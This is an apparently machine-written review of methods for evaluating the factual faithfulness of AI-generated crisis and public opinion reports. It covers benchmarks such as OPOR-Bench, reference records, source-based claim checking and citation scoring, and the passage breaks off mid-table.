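# Measuring the factual faithfulness of long AI-written reports drawn from many news articles and social media posts

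## The reports, their sources and the kinds of error

An online public opinion report condenses the news coverage and social media discussion of one event into a structured document for the people who have to respond to it. The event is usually a crisis, such as a flood, a train crash or a disease outbreak. Analysts have traditionally written these reports by hand, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now take in hundreds of articles and posts about an event and produce the whole report in one pass. The output reads well whether or not its contents come from those documents, so measuring its faithfulness requires checking it against them.

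### Who wants these reports, and what is in them

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OPOR-Bench*, a benchmark of 463 crisis events, see governments and companies as the customers for such reports. They argue that manual reporting takes too long, so officials and firms often miss the period when a response would do the most good. China already has an industry that serves this demand. According to Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, the Chinese firm GoLaxy was marketing a "Public Opinion Monitoring System" to government and corporate clients as early as 2009. Its promotional material cited the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as the sort of crisis the system could catch.

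Relief agencies have a similar need. A United Nations information service for them publishes over 50,000 reports a year, according to ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information*. The agencies' nearest equivalent is the situation report, which Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, describes as a dated, attributed document that helps coordinate a response. Intelligence analysts write situation reports too. In *SMARTBOOK*, Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked with ten analysts to design a system that drafts such reports from news articles. The researchers note that reports written by people are slow to produce and can themselves contain bias and factual errors.

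Yu and colleagues divide an online public opinion report into five parts. The title identifies the crisis, its type and its date. The summary is about 100 to 150 words long and covers what happened, where, when, why and to whom, along with the impact, including deaths and damage. The timeline follows public attention more than the event. It has an incubation period of low activity, a peak period in which discussion grows very fast, and a decline period in which most people lose interest but those directly affected keep talking.

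The focus section describes what people are saying during the peak. It treats "netizens" (ordinary users) separately from "authoritative institutions" (such as news outlets, government agencies and charities). For each group, the model has to give the main topics, the emotional tone and two or three key viewpoints, using excerpts from the posts where it can. The report ends with suggestions of at most 200 words, which might propose a communication strategy, a public relations campaign or a policy change.

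These parts contain both claims, which are single statements that someone could check, and advice. "Nineteen people died" is a claim about the event, and "Residents blame the dam operator" is a claim about what people wrote. "The operator should publish its water-release records" is advice. No source document can make advice true or false, although the advice may rest on a false claim.

### Why the sources are difficult

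The source collection is the set of articles and posts that the model receives for one event. In OPOR-Bench it averages about 19 news articles and 401 posts, or some 32,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), split roughly evenly between the two. Other collections are far larger. *DQNC2S* (2024), a paper on summaries for emergency responders, lists 37,598 separate texts for four days of a 2018 flood in Maryland.

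Much of this material is repetitive, which makes new facts easy to miss. In *GlobeSumm*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave three annotators 50 pairs of news articles, each pair about the same event. Each annotator found around 190 facts that both articles in a pair shared, more than 480 that appeared in only one, and about 40 conflicts. That is an average of about four shared facts, nearly ten unshared ones and a little under one conflict per pair. Researchers use the term "information distillation" for picking out and combining the few facts that matter from such material.

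The contradictions have different causes, which need different treatment. Some arise because the situation has changed. Ye and colleagues give the example of a later article that raises the death toll from floods and landslides in Rwanda to 129, and their rule is to replace the old figure with the new one. When articles disagree because their writers take different sides, the rule is to keep both views and stay neutral. Other contradictions arise because an article is wrong, such as one that placed Hurricane Otis at 5 on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes. A model that confuses these causes will make errors, such as presenting an old death toll and its replacement as rival estimates.

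Even a single article can change after it is published. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) includes an Associated Press story about an earthquake in western Turkey that at first mentioned only frightened residents and damaged buildings. The rewritten version added that at least ten people were injured. In *Detect, Remask, Repair*, Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) built a test set of artificial news timelines in which later reports revise numbers, locations and dates, shift responsibility from one party to another, or reverse an outcome. Such changes can affect death tolls and blame, which a crisis report can hardly leave out.

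Social media posts bring other problems. *MASH* (Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues, 2025) labelled 59,607 posts about hurricanes in the autumn of 2024. The average post had 119 words on Reddit but only 21 on TikTok and 18 on YouTube, where much of the content is in the video. Between 11% and 18% of posts showed political bias, depending on the platform. About 7% of Reddit posts and 18% of TikTok and YouTube posts made false claims, and a further 5% to 19% were impossible to verify.

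Worse, the falsehoods are most concentrated where a report most needs good information. The share of false claims peaked at around 40% while Hurricanes Helene and Milton were striking, and deaths and injuries were the topic most strongly associated with false information. These shares are estimates based on labels from a language model with access to web search, which matched the majority of human checkers in 92% to 97% of sampled cases, depending on the platform.

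In Texas, for example, floods in July 2025 killed more than 130 people, according to CCDH's *Extreme Weather* (2025), a study by a group that campaigns against online misinformation. People online blamed companies that seed clouds to produce rain, and executives at those companies received death threats, according to ASIS International, which cites news agency reporting. A report on public reaction to the floods should mention that belief, because people held it and acted on it, but should not give cloud seeding as the cause of the floods.

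### Faithfulness, factuality and agreement with the record

A report is faithful if the source collection supports its claims, and factual if those claims are true, whatever the sources contain. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) make the same distinction in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, but usage varies, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field with several overlapping vocabularies. A report can easily have one property without the other. A report that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false. If the model adds a correct fact from its training that none of the documents contain, that part of the report is true but unfaithful.

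A reference record is a set of structured facts about the event that researchers use as an answer key. A report agrees with the record when it matches entries such as the start date, the country, the number of deaths and the causes. This is separate from being faithful to the sources. Yu and colleagues describe their comparison with such a record as a test of whether a model stays "faithful to the provided source material". This is a loose use of "faithful", because the record is not among the documents the model receives.

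A hallucination is a statement in the report that the source collection contradicts or does not support. In an example from the *Comprehensive taxonomy*, an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary contradicts it by stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine. Unsupported statements are harder to judge. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about a London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article never gave it.

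Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a correct addition should count as an error, and were themselves willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Over 90% of the additions from outside the article in their own data were wrong, which is a reason for caution, although the models they tested are now very old. More recent evidence shows that a strict rule can penalise correct additions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five current models. On science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source article counted as evidence, but their scores recovered once the checkers could also consult outside knowledge.

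Strictness is easier to justify in a crisis report. An official who acts on a death toll needs to know which document it came from, and while the event is still unfolding there may be no established outside knowledge to check it against.

Another kind of error is omission, where the report leaves out an important fact that is in the source collection. If the fact was never in the collection, its absence from the report is not the model's error.

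### An invented example

The following flood is invented. On day 1 a news article reports 12 dead, and on day 3 another reports 19. An official post says the cause is under investigation, and two residents post that the dam operator is to blame. Months later, researchers write a reference record that gives the death toll as 21 and the cause as heavy rain. A model given only the two articles and three posts writes: "Nineteen people died in the flood, which the dam operator caused."

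That sentence contains two claims. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) treats a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every factual claim in it, so the whole sentence fails. The table separates the claims to show where the error is, if the record is correct and complete, and adds three other things the model might have written.

| Statement | Do the sources support it? | Is it true? | Does it agree with the record? |
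|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people died (in the report) | Yes, the day 3 article | No, the final toll was 21 | No |
| The dam operator caused the flood (in the report) | No | No | No |
| The toll reported on day 3 was 19 | Yes | Yes | The record has only the final toll |
| Residents blame the dam operator | Yes, two posts | Yes | The record has no entry for this |
| 21 people died | No | Yes | Yes |

The death toll of 19 is faithful to the sources but wrong. The day 1 figure of 12 does not contradict it, because that was an earlier count of a rising number. Adding the date would have made the statement true. To match the record, the model would have had to write 21, which would have been a hallucination because that number appears nowhere in its sources.

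The claim about the dam operator is a hallucination of the unsupported kind. The official post does not contradict it, since an open investigation could still find the operator to blame. The residents' posts do blame the operator, however, so a checker that accepted any matching sentence in the collection would pass the claim. Calling it unsupported means treating the posts as good evidence of what residents think but poor evidence of why the river rose. The report also omits the investigation, which would matter to a reader deciding how to respond to the accusation.

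### Precision, recall and three ways of measuring

Nearly all the scoring methods use the terms precision and recall. Precision is the share of the report's content that is correct, and recall is the share of the content it should include that it does include. For the figures in a machine-written situation report, Kumar defines precision as the share of its numbers that also appear in a human-written report from the same day, and recall as the share of the human report's numbers that also appear in the machine's.

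Either precision or recall is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A report that said only "The toll reported on day 3 was 19" would have perfect precision against the sources but tell the reader very little. Copying out every article and post would give perfect recall, but the report would be too long to read.

Researchers measure these reports in three main ways, and the flood report scores differently on each. The first is to compare the report with a reference record of what people later established about the event. Neither the death toll nor the cause matches, so the flood report scores zero out of two. The second is to check whether the source documents given to the model support each claim, and one of the two claims passes. The third is to count how many "nuggets" the report includes, meaning facts that assessors decided a good report should contain. If the nuggets for the flood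 are the latest reported toll, the open investigation and the residents' accusation, the report contains one of the three.

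## First view: compare the report with a structured record of the event

Scoring the flood report meant comparing its death toll and cause with those in the reference record, without reading the source documents. OPOR-Bench applies the same method to 463 events, with more fields and a graded scale.

### The case for a fixed record

A reference record has the same fields for every event, so researchers can score a report on a cyclone and a report on a train crash in the same way, then average the scores over hundreds of events to compare models. If each event had its own list of questions, a low average might only mean that some lists were harder than others.

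Checking a report against the record also requires little reading. In OPOR-Bench, the average record is 471 tokens long, about one seventieth the length of the average source collection. The shorter length matters because five models, each writing reports in two ways, would produce 4,630 reports on 463 events. When Yu and colleagues asked three experts to score reports by hand, each expert scored 550.

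Most importantly, the record contains the facts that readers need first: what happened, where, when, why and how many people died. A crisis report can get dozens of minor details right and still fail an official who reads it by giving the wrong death toll. A record that researchers compile after the event can also expose mistakes that a comparison with the sources would miss, such as an early death toll that every newspaper repeated and officials later corrected.

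### Building OPOR-Bench

Yu and colleagues found just 95 usable events in several existing datasets of crisis events, which contained only social media posts. They added 368 events from 2018 to 2025, which they found in Wikipedia's lists of disasters and in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. Together, the 463 events run from 2012 to 2025 and cover 108 countries. Of these events, 40% are from Asia and 29% from North America, but only 3% are from South America.

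Human-caused crises make up 55% of the events and natural disasters 45%. Cyclones are the largest group, with 120 events, followed by 87 traffic accidents and 76 industrial accidents. Other groups are much smaller, including 26 floods and 21 wildfires.

Yu and colleagues downloaded the news articles listed as references on each event's Wikipedia page and ranked them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to keep the collection focused on the event. This produced 8,842 articles. They also collected 185,554 tweets through the official interface of X (formerly Twitter), posted between one week before each event and one month after it. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the material is text only and mostly in English.

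The articles come from the reference list of the same Wikipedia page as the reference record, so they are likely to contain the facts in the record. However, the benchmark can include only events that have a Wikipedia page with a usable reference list, which favours crises that attracted a lot of attention.

### From a Wikipedia page to a record

A small OpenAI model called gpt-4o-mini writes most of the record. It receives the text of the Wikipedia page and a prompt that defines each field, and it returns the answers in a fixed format. For time, it gives the start date, the duration in days and a sentence on how the event developed. For location, it gives the main country and a list of the other places affected. For impact, it gives the death toll as a whole number and a description of the economic damage. Other fields cover the type of event, the parties involved and the causes.

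If the page does not contain a piece of information, the model must enter "null", which marks the field as empty. This rule discourages guessing and distinguishes a page that reports no deaths, recorded as zero, from one that gives no death toll.

The exception is the dates when public attention rose and fell, which six master's and PhD students set by hand, working in pairs and settling disagreements by discussion.

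Yu and colleagues publish no accuracy figure for the facts extracted for the rest of the record. They chose gpt-4o-mini after testing seven models on a different task, deciding whether the author of a tweet was an ordinary user or an institution. It scored 0.78 on a measure that combines precision and recall, slightly below the best model's 0.81, and it cost less. Classifying a tweet is quite unlike finding the right death toll in a long article that may give several.

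A mistake in the record would count against every correct report on that event. But it would affect all five models, so it should distort their scores more than their ranking.

### EM-DAT as a source of records

Researchers who distrust records written by a model could take them from a disaster database instead. In EM-DAT, which Yu and colleagues used to find events, people have already filled in many of the fields that a reference record needs. According to *EM-DAT* (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025), staff at the University of Louvain in Belgium have maintained the database since 1988. It covers more than 26,000 disasters going back to 1900. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster normally qualifies if it caused at least ten deaths, affected at least 100 people, or led to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. The staff publish an entry only when at least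 two sources support it, and they review each year's entries early the next year.

The database's documentation, EM-DAT (2023), includes a tutorial that shows how many entries have each field filled in. The tutorial uses a January 2024 download of 15,560 entries, each covering one disaster in one country. The percentages below come from the tutorial's counts.

| Information | Entries that have it |
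|---|---|
| Type of disaster | 100% |
| Country | 100% |
| Day it started | 90% |
| Deaths | 80% |
| People affected | 74% |
| Factors that led to it, such as heavy rain | 25% |
| Total economic damage | 20% |
| Parties involved | No such field |

EM-DAT would therefore make a good answer key for the type, place, date and death toll, but a poor one for causes, and it could not be used to check the parties involved. Causes and parties matter when people are arguing over blame. A scorer also could not tell whether a report was wrong to give an impact figure that EM-DAT leaves blank, because EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content* explains that a blank can mean either that there was no impact or that nobody reported one.

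Even a filled field needs careful reading. The figure for total deaths includes missing people whom officials presume dead. If a flood left 19 people confirmed dead and two missing and presumed dead, the entry would be 21, and a report that correctly gave 19 confirmed deaths would not match it. If a source mentions only "hundreds of injured", the staff enter 200. When sources disagree, the database manager chooses a figure without a fixed rule. In EM-DAT's example, an official report gives 200 deaths, while a news article cites regional authorities who put the toll at 243 dead and missing. The manager may prefer the article because its figure is more precise.

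The database also relies on the same kind of material as the reports. Delforge and colleagues show that its most-used source from 2000 to 2023 was the news agency Agence France-Presse, and it also uses Wikipedia. It is useful as a record more because it is compiled later and checked by people than because its evidence is independent. Its coverage is weaker for sub-Saharan Africa and for heat waves. It also excludes conflict, violence and terrorism, so it could not supply records for the 26 violent events in OPOR-Bench. Its long-standing funding from the US government's aid agency ended in early 2025.

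### How the Fact-Checker scores a report

Yu and colleagues use a language model to give each report 15 scores, each from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("excellent"). Seven come from a component called the Fact-Checker, which compares the title, summary and timeline dates with the reference record. The other eight are for the report's suggestions and its account of public opinion, which the Opinion-Miner tool checks against the posts.

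The table gives the top and bottom of the scale for each of the seven marks. In the rubric, "the source" means the reference record.

| Mark | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | It identifies the crisis "precisely and unambiguously" | No event name or relevant keyword |
| Event nature | A full and accurate account of the type of event | It "fails to mention or misrepresents" the type |
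| Time and place | Both clear and accurate, with context | Neither appears, or the information is completely incorrect |
| Involved parties | All significant parties, with their roles | "No mention of involved parties, or completely misidentifies them" |
| Causes | A thorough and accurate analysis | No mention, or causes "completely unrelated to the source" |
| Impact | A thorough account of the effects | No mention, or unrelated effects |
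| Timeline dates | All four reference dates correct | None correct |

The mark for dates is a simple count, but the others require judgement, and the levels between 1 and 5 depend heavily on how much detail the report gives. For causes, a "partial analysis" that lacks depth earns a 3, the main causes with some background earn a 4, and a thorough analysis earns a 5. A summary that correctly names the cause in three words could therefore get a middling mark. This is demanding for a short summary, which also has to cover everything else.

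Deaths are scored only as part of impact, together with economic damage and effects on communities and the environment. A report with the wrong death toll could still score reasonably well on impact if it described the other effects in detail. This weakens one of the best arguments for using a record, which is that it focuses on the facts readers need most. A simpler scorer could check the death toll directly, since the record stores it as a whole number.

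### Scoring the invented flood report

Suppose the summary is the invented one-sentence report, "Nineteen people died in the flood, which the dam operator caused." The record gives a start date and a country as well as the 21 deaths and the heavy rain, but its field for involved parties is null. The five marks for the summary might look like this.

| Mark | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event nature | 3 | The word "flood" gives the type of event but no detail |
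| Time and place | 1 | The sentence has neither |
| Involved parties | 1 or 2 | The sentence names the dam operator, but the record has nothing to compare it with |
| Causes | 1 | The record gives heavy rain |
| Impact | 2 or 3 | The sentence gives a death toll, but it is off by two and there is nothing else |

The average is between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the scorer, because the rubric has gaps. It has no instruction for a null field, so one scorer might treat the dam operator as a misidentified party and another might give some credit for naming someone. It also has no rule for a number that is close but wrong. A death toll of 19 and one of 1,900 are both incorrect, and the scorer has to decide how much the size of the error matters.

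### What the five models scored

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, which were leading models in 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote reports both all at once (the "end-to-end" method) and as five separately written sections (the "modular" method). The main results use GPT-4o as the scorer because its scores matched human experts' more closely than DeepSeek-V3's did.

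| Model | Overall average | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.71 | 3.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.67 | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.63 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o | 3.61 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.52 | 2.91 |

The best and worst models differ by only 0.19 points overall. All of them scored lower on factual consistency, the part that uses the Fact-Checker, than on the rest of the report. Their average scores for suggestions, between 3.93 and 4.00, raise the overall score, but the scorer judges suggestions from its own knowledge, with no record or source document to check them against. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a report has its facts right.

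The published factual consistency figures match an average of the title mark, the mean of the five summary marks, and the mark for timeline dates. The dates therefore make up a third of each figure, while the cause of the disaster makes up only a fifteenth. Averaging the marks for each field over the five models and both writing methods shows how much this weighting matters.

| Mark | Average |
|---|---|
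| Title | 4.27 |
| Event nature | 4.27 |
| Time and place | 3.89 |
| Impact | 3.49 |
| Causes | 3.41 |
| Involved parties | 2.56 |
| Timeline dates | 1.25 |

The models nearly always identified the crisis and usually got its location right. They did less well on its effects and causes, and very badly on the timeline dates, which are for turning points in public attention, not the disaster. Without the dates, the average of the remaining six marks would be about 3.5 to 3.8, depending on the model. The overall average of around 3 might therefore make the models look much worse at basic facts than they were.

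Reports written end-to-end scored slightly higher on average than modular ones, with 4.39 versus 4.15 for the title and 3.58 versus 3.47 for the summary.

All five models also scored higher on human-caused crises than on natural disasters. Scores were highest for industrial and traffic accidents and lowest for wildfires and floods. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how information about an event is organised. An industrial accident usually has a clear chain of causes and often an official investigation report that sets it out. Information about a wildfire or a flood comes in fragments from many places, and it can be hard to say when the event began or ended.

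This is plausible, but Yu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and do not test it. The same facts could make the record less reliable. According to EM-DAT, no universal protocol defines when a disaster begins and ends, or how large an area it covers. If a flood has several defensible start dates and the record contains one of them, a report that gives another will lose marks even though it isn't clearly wrong.

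The amount of source material is another possible explanation. Wildfires averaged 768 tweets per event and floods 551, compared with 342 for industrial accidents and 275 for traffic accidents. Separating these explanations would require comparing different types of events with similar amounts of material and records of similar quality, which is difficult with so few floods and wildfires.

Newer models have replaced all five models in the study, so the scores are little evidence of what current systems can do. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The journal version of the paper, which came out that year, repeats the original results, and Yu and colleagues provide the data only on request. Newer tests of report writing include *AnalystBench* (2026), in which Pham, Wang and colleagues evaluate 20 professional tasks with checklists and checks against the source documents.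 The tasks and scoring are different, so the results cannot show whether models have improved on OPOR-Bench.

### The same score for silence and error

For all five summary marks, a score of 1 can mean either that the report left the information out or that it got the information completely wrong. Better models would not solve this problem with the scale.

In the invented flood example, the original report blames the dam operator, which earns a 1 for causes because the record lists heavy rain as the cause. The report would also have earned a 1 if the model had written nothing about the cause. A report that said officials were still investigating would match the official post in the source collection, but on a strict reading it would also earn a 1 because it gives no cause.

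An official who read the first version might publicly accuse a company that had done nothing wrong. After reading the second, the official would at least know that the cause was missing and could look for it. After reading the third, the official would know not to assign blame yet. A scale that gives all three versions the same mark provides no reason to prefer a model that omits the cause over one that states a false one.

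Averaging hides the difference between omitting a cause and inventing one. Suppose two models each write 100 reports and score 4 for causes on 80 of them. In the other 20, one model omits the cause and the other invents one. Both average 3.4, almost exactly the average for causes in OPOR-Bench. A government agency choosing between them could not tell from these scores that one model makes a false accusation in a fifth of its reports.

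The low average of 2.56 for involved parties is ambiguous in the same way. The models may have often misidentified who was involved, or they may have left the parties out because the prompt did not request them. The published prompt for writing a modular summary asks for the type of crisis, the event and its location, the cause, the impact and the time, but not the parties. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, but reading a sample of the low-scoring reports probably would.

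A better scale would be easy to design. For each non-null field in the record, the scorer could mark the report's value as correct, missing or wrong. Researchers could then report the share of stated facts that were wrong separately from the share of recorded facts that were missing. This would keep the advantages of a fixed record, including its low cost and being able to compare hundreds of events.

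Yu and colleagues list testing with deliberately flawed reports as future work. Such a test could measure the problem directly. Researchers could take a good report, delete the cause from one copy, replace it with a false cause in another, and score both. If the scorer followed the current rubric, both copies would get a 1 for causes.

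## Second view: check every statement against the source documents

A scorer who has only the reference record cannot tell whether the claim about the dam operator came from the source collection or from the model. In the second method, the scorer instead compares each claim in the report with the articles and posts that the model received.

### The case for going back to the sources

To tell whether a report is faithful to its sources, a checker must compare it with those documents, because a report can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not it matches the record.

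The method also covers much more of the report than OPOR-Bench's Fact-Checker, which checks only the title, the summary and four dates. A check against the sources can test any factual sentence and leaves out only the advice. For example, it can test which bridge closed or what a minister promised, even though a record is unlikely to have a field for either.

The method also separates omissions from errors, because a report can fail the check only for what it states. OPOR-Bench's scale often scores the two alike. Finally, the method works during the flood, when officials need the report and nobody has compiled a record yet.

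### From a report to a score

The checker starts by splitting the report into claims, and how large each claim should be is a matter of judgement. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* that a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, while a very small fragment often lacks the context needed to check it. "It rose by seven", for example, can't be checked without knowing what rose. The usual solution is to rewrite each claim to stand alone, with names, places and dates in place of pronouns. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, lists this rewriting among the ways a check can go wrong, because the model may fill in the wrong place or time and leave the checker testing a claim that the report never made.

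Next, the checker looks for passages that might support each claim. If the search misses the right passage, a faithful claim will look unsupported. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, asked analysts to judge passages that software had matched to summary sentences. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, had written the summaries by paraphrasing sentences extracted from the sources, which should have made matching easy. The analysts found full support for at least 74% of sentences about newswire stories and cyber threats. For CrisisFACTS, a dataset of tweets, Reddit posts and news snippets about disasters, the figure was 58.9%. The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from worse summaries rather than worse matching.

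The third step is to test for entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A language model usually judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Similar wording is not enough because, as Guan notes, software that groups texts by similarity places "30 killed" close to "47 killed".

Some checkers use questions instead. *LongSumEval* (2026) turns a summary's claims into questions, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. For the flood report, the answer to "How many people died?" would be 19 in the report but both 12 and 19 in the sources, so the comparison would need a rule for figures that change.

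The last step is to combine the verdicts. According to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), a well-known checker called FActScore computes the proportion of claims that external evidence supports. With the source collection as the evidence, the same calculation measures faithfulness:

**faithfulness score = supported claims ÷ all claims**

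This is precision, with the sources as the standard of what is correct.

A checker that reads one document at a time also needs a way to combine the scores from different documents. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) compared several options in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. The one that agreed best with human judgements took each sentence's highest score from any document, then averaged those scores over the sentences. This makes sense for news, because one supporting article is enough, and averaging over the documents would penalise a claim for every article that covered something else.

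### Scoring the invented flood report again

The table applies this rule to the sentence "Nineteen people died in the flood, which the dam operator caused." A 1 means the document supports the claim.

| Document | 19 people died | The dam operator caused the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 article (12 dead) | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3 article (19 dead) | 1 | 0 |
| Official post (cause under investigation) | 0 | 0 |
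| First resident's post | 0 | 0 |
| Second resident's post | 0 | 0 |
| **Highest verdict** | **1** | **0** |

One of the two claims has support, so the score is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

The zeros for the residents' posts come from treating those posts as evidence of opinion only, which the entailment test does not require. If a resident wrote "the dam operator caused this flood", a checker applying the definition literally would find that the post entails the claim and give the report 100%. This matters a great deal in a collection like OPOR-Bench's, which has far more posts than articles.

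Taking the highest verdict also lets outdated claims pass. If the report had said "Twelve people died", the claim would have passed because the day 1 article supported it, even though the day 3 article had a newer figure. To catch this, the checker would also have to look for later documents that contradict the claim.

### Claims that draw on several documents

Suppose the report had said, "The reported death toll rose from 12 to 19 in two days." This is faithful to the sources. But the day 1 article has only the first figure and the day 3 article may have only the second, so neither entails the whole claim. A checker that tests the claim against each document separately and takes the highest score would then give it a zero.

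This failure is awkward because combining facts from different documents is a large part of a crisis report's purpose. A model that copied single sentences from articles would avoid the penalty.

One remedy is to split the claim further, into the toll on day 1 and the toll on day 3. This works for figures, but it can lose the connection between them, which matters more when the connecting word is "because". Another remedy is to show the checker several passages together. B and colleagues gave analysts three matched sentences instead of one, because a summary sentence may combine several, and the analysts appeared to find better support.

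The checker can also read the whole collection at once. Wan and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o as the checker, this was slightly more accurate on average than checking against each document separately, but the results varied with the order of the documents.

Guan instead changes how the summary is written. The system extracts claims from every document, groups the equivalent ones and writes each sentence from those groups, so one sentence can cite several sources. On 450 statements for which people had found support in at least two documents, recall of that support rose from 38% to 64%, which still leaves more than a third of it missing.

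### True statements in a misleading order

Splitting a report into claims can also hide errors, since true claims can add up to a false account. Suppose the residents blamed the dam operator before officials opened their investigation. A report that presented these events in reverse order could suggest that the investigation prompted the accusations, but both claims would pass if the checker tested them separately.

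Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie to measure how well checkers detect summaries that put true events in a false order. They started with 1,303 long texts from television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. A language model broke each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled the events by varying amounts. The model then wrote a new summary presenting the events as if they had happened in that order. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the overall meaning.

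The researchers measured how often each checker scored a correct summary above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, which tests each small fact separately, did no better than guessing, at 50.5%. The same underlying model, gpt-4o-mini, reached 64.2% when it read the whole summary and gave a single score. That was the best result of any checker tested, but it fell to 58.6% for the most lightly shuffled summaries.

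Zheng and colleagues then designed a checker that tests the order of events as well as the individual facts, and it beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points. All of these results come from fiction and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to news reports and current systems. But FActScore's failure has more to do with its design, because a stronger model would have the same difficulty if it saw only one undated fact at a time.

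Mistakes in the order of events are easier to catch in crisis reports than in stories, because the events usually have dates. If each claim keeps its date, putting events in the wrong order produces a wrong date, which an ordinary check can catch.

### How accurate the checkers are

Wan and colleagues combined eight datasets containing 1,020 long summaries that people had judged for faithfulness. The sources included news articles, government reports, scientific papers, meetings and short stories. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

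| Checker | All eight datasets | MultiNews | DiverseSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all documents together | 64.1% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o, highest verdict from any document | 63.3% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| MiniCheck, highest verdict from any document | 63.3% | 56.6% | 49.3% |

MiniCheck, a much smaller model built for checking claims, matched GPT-4o on average when both tested documents separately, so a cheap checker need not be much worse than an expensive one. More worryingly, the results were not far above chance on MultiNews and DiverseSumm, the two datasets in which each summary covers several news articles and so the closest to a crisis report. DiverseSumm is also easier than OPOR-Bench, since it has about half as many articles per summary and no social media posts.

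These checkers date from 2024, but later ones also had trouble. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The researchers compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about four fifths of which were faithful to the supplied document. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, the judges scored 80 and 85 at recognising the faithful responses but only 50 and 46 at recognising the unfaithful ones.

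The choice of checker can also change which model looks best. Liu and colleagues ran four claim-splitting checkers on the same summaries, using outside knowledge as evidence. All four gave human summaries higher scores on average than the models' summaries, but no model came first on all four.

### Problems with the human labels

These accuracy figures are reliable only if the human judgements are right. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence has support, but many collect just one label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* investigates whether annotators follow this strict rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

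The study used five language models to judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts in two ways. Taking the lowest verdict follows the strict rule that one bad sentence fails the summary, while taking the average gives partial credit. If people followed the strict rule, their labels should track the lowest verdict more closely. The labels instead tracked the average more closely for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

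The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand to see whether the models' mistakes could explain the pattern, since a single mistake can change the lowest verdict completely but moves the average only a little. They concluded that the models' error rates were too low to explain it. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences as unfaithful. A reviewer examined 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were errors.

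That sample is small, and the share of supposedly faithful summaries with such warnings ranged from 2% in one benchmark to 40% in another. Still, a checker can be marked wrong for catching a real error that a human missed. A balanced accuracy of 64% might therefore understate how good a strict checker is or overstate how good a lenient one is.

Neither rule is ideal for a long report. With averaging, a report with one false accusation among 40 claims scores 97.5%. The strict rule fails that report, but it also fails one whose only mistake is the name of a bridge, and it becomes harsher as reports get longer. If a model got each claim right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 67% of its 40-claim reports would have no errors. A list of the failed claims would be more useful to an official than either score.

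### Citations

When the model cites a passage for each statement in a report, a person or a checker can go straight to that passage instead of searching hundreds of documents.

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, support. Citation precision is the share of individual citations that support the statement they are attached to. The names are confusing because citation recall is closer to what precision means elsewhere. Citation recall is calculated the same way as the faithfulness score, except that only the cited passages count as evidence.

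Suppose the flood report cites both news articles for the death toll and one resident's post for the cause. The day 3 article supports the toll, but the post is not good evidence of the cause, so citation recall is one out of two. Only one of the three citations supports its statement, so citation precision is one out of three. Removing the citation to the day 1 article would raise precision to one out of two without changing the report's text.

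*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) applied these measures to something close to an online public opinion report. The paper's system covered 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and riots in the UK, using 1,117 documents. For each event, it grouped related paragraphs, generated questions about them and answered the questions with citations. Human annotators checked 130 answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

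| Measure | Full support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall (claims) | 76.4% | 5.9% |
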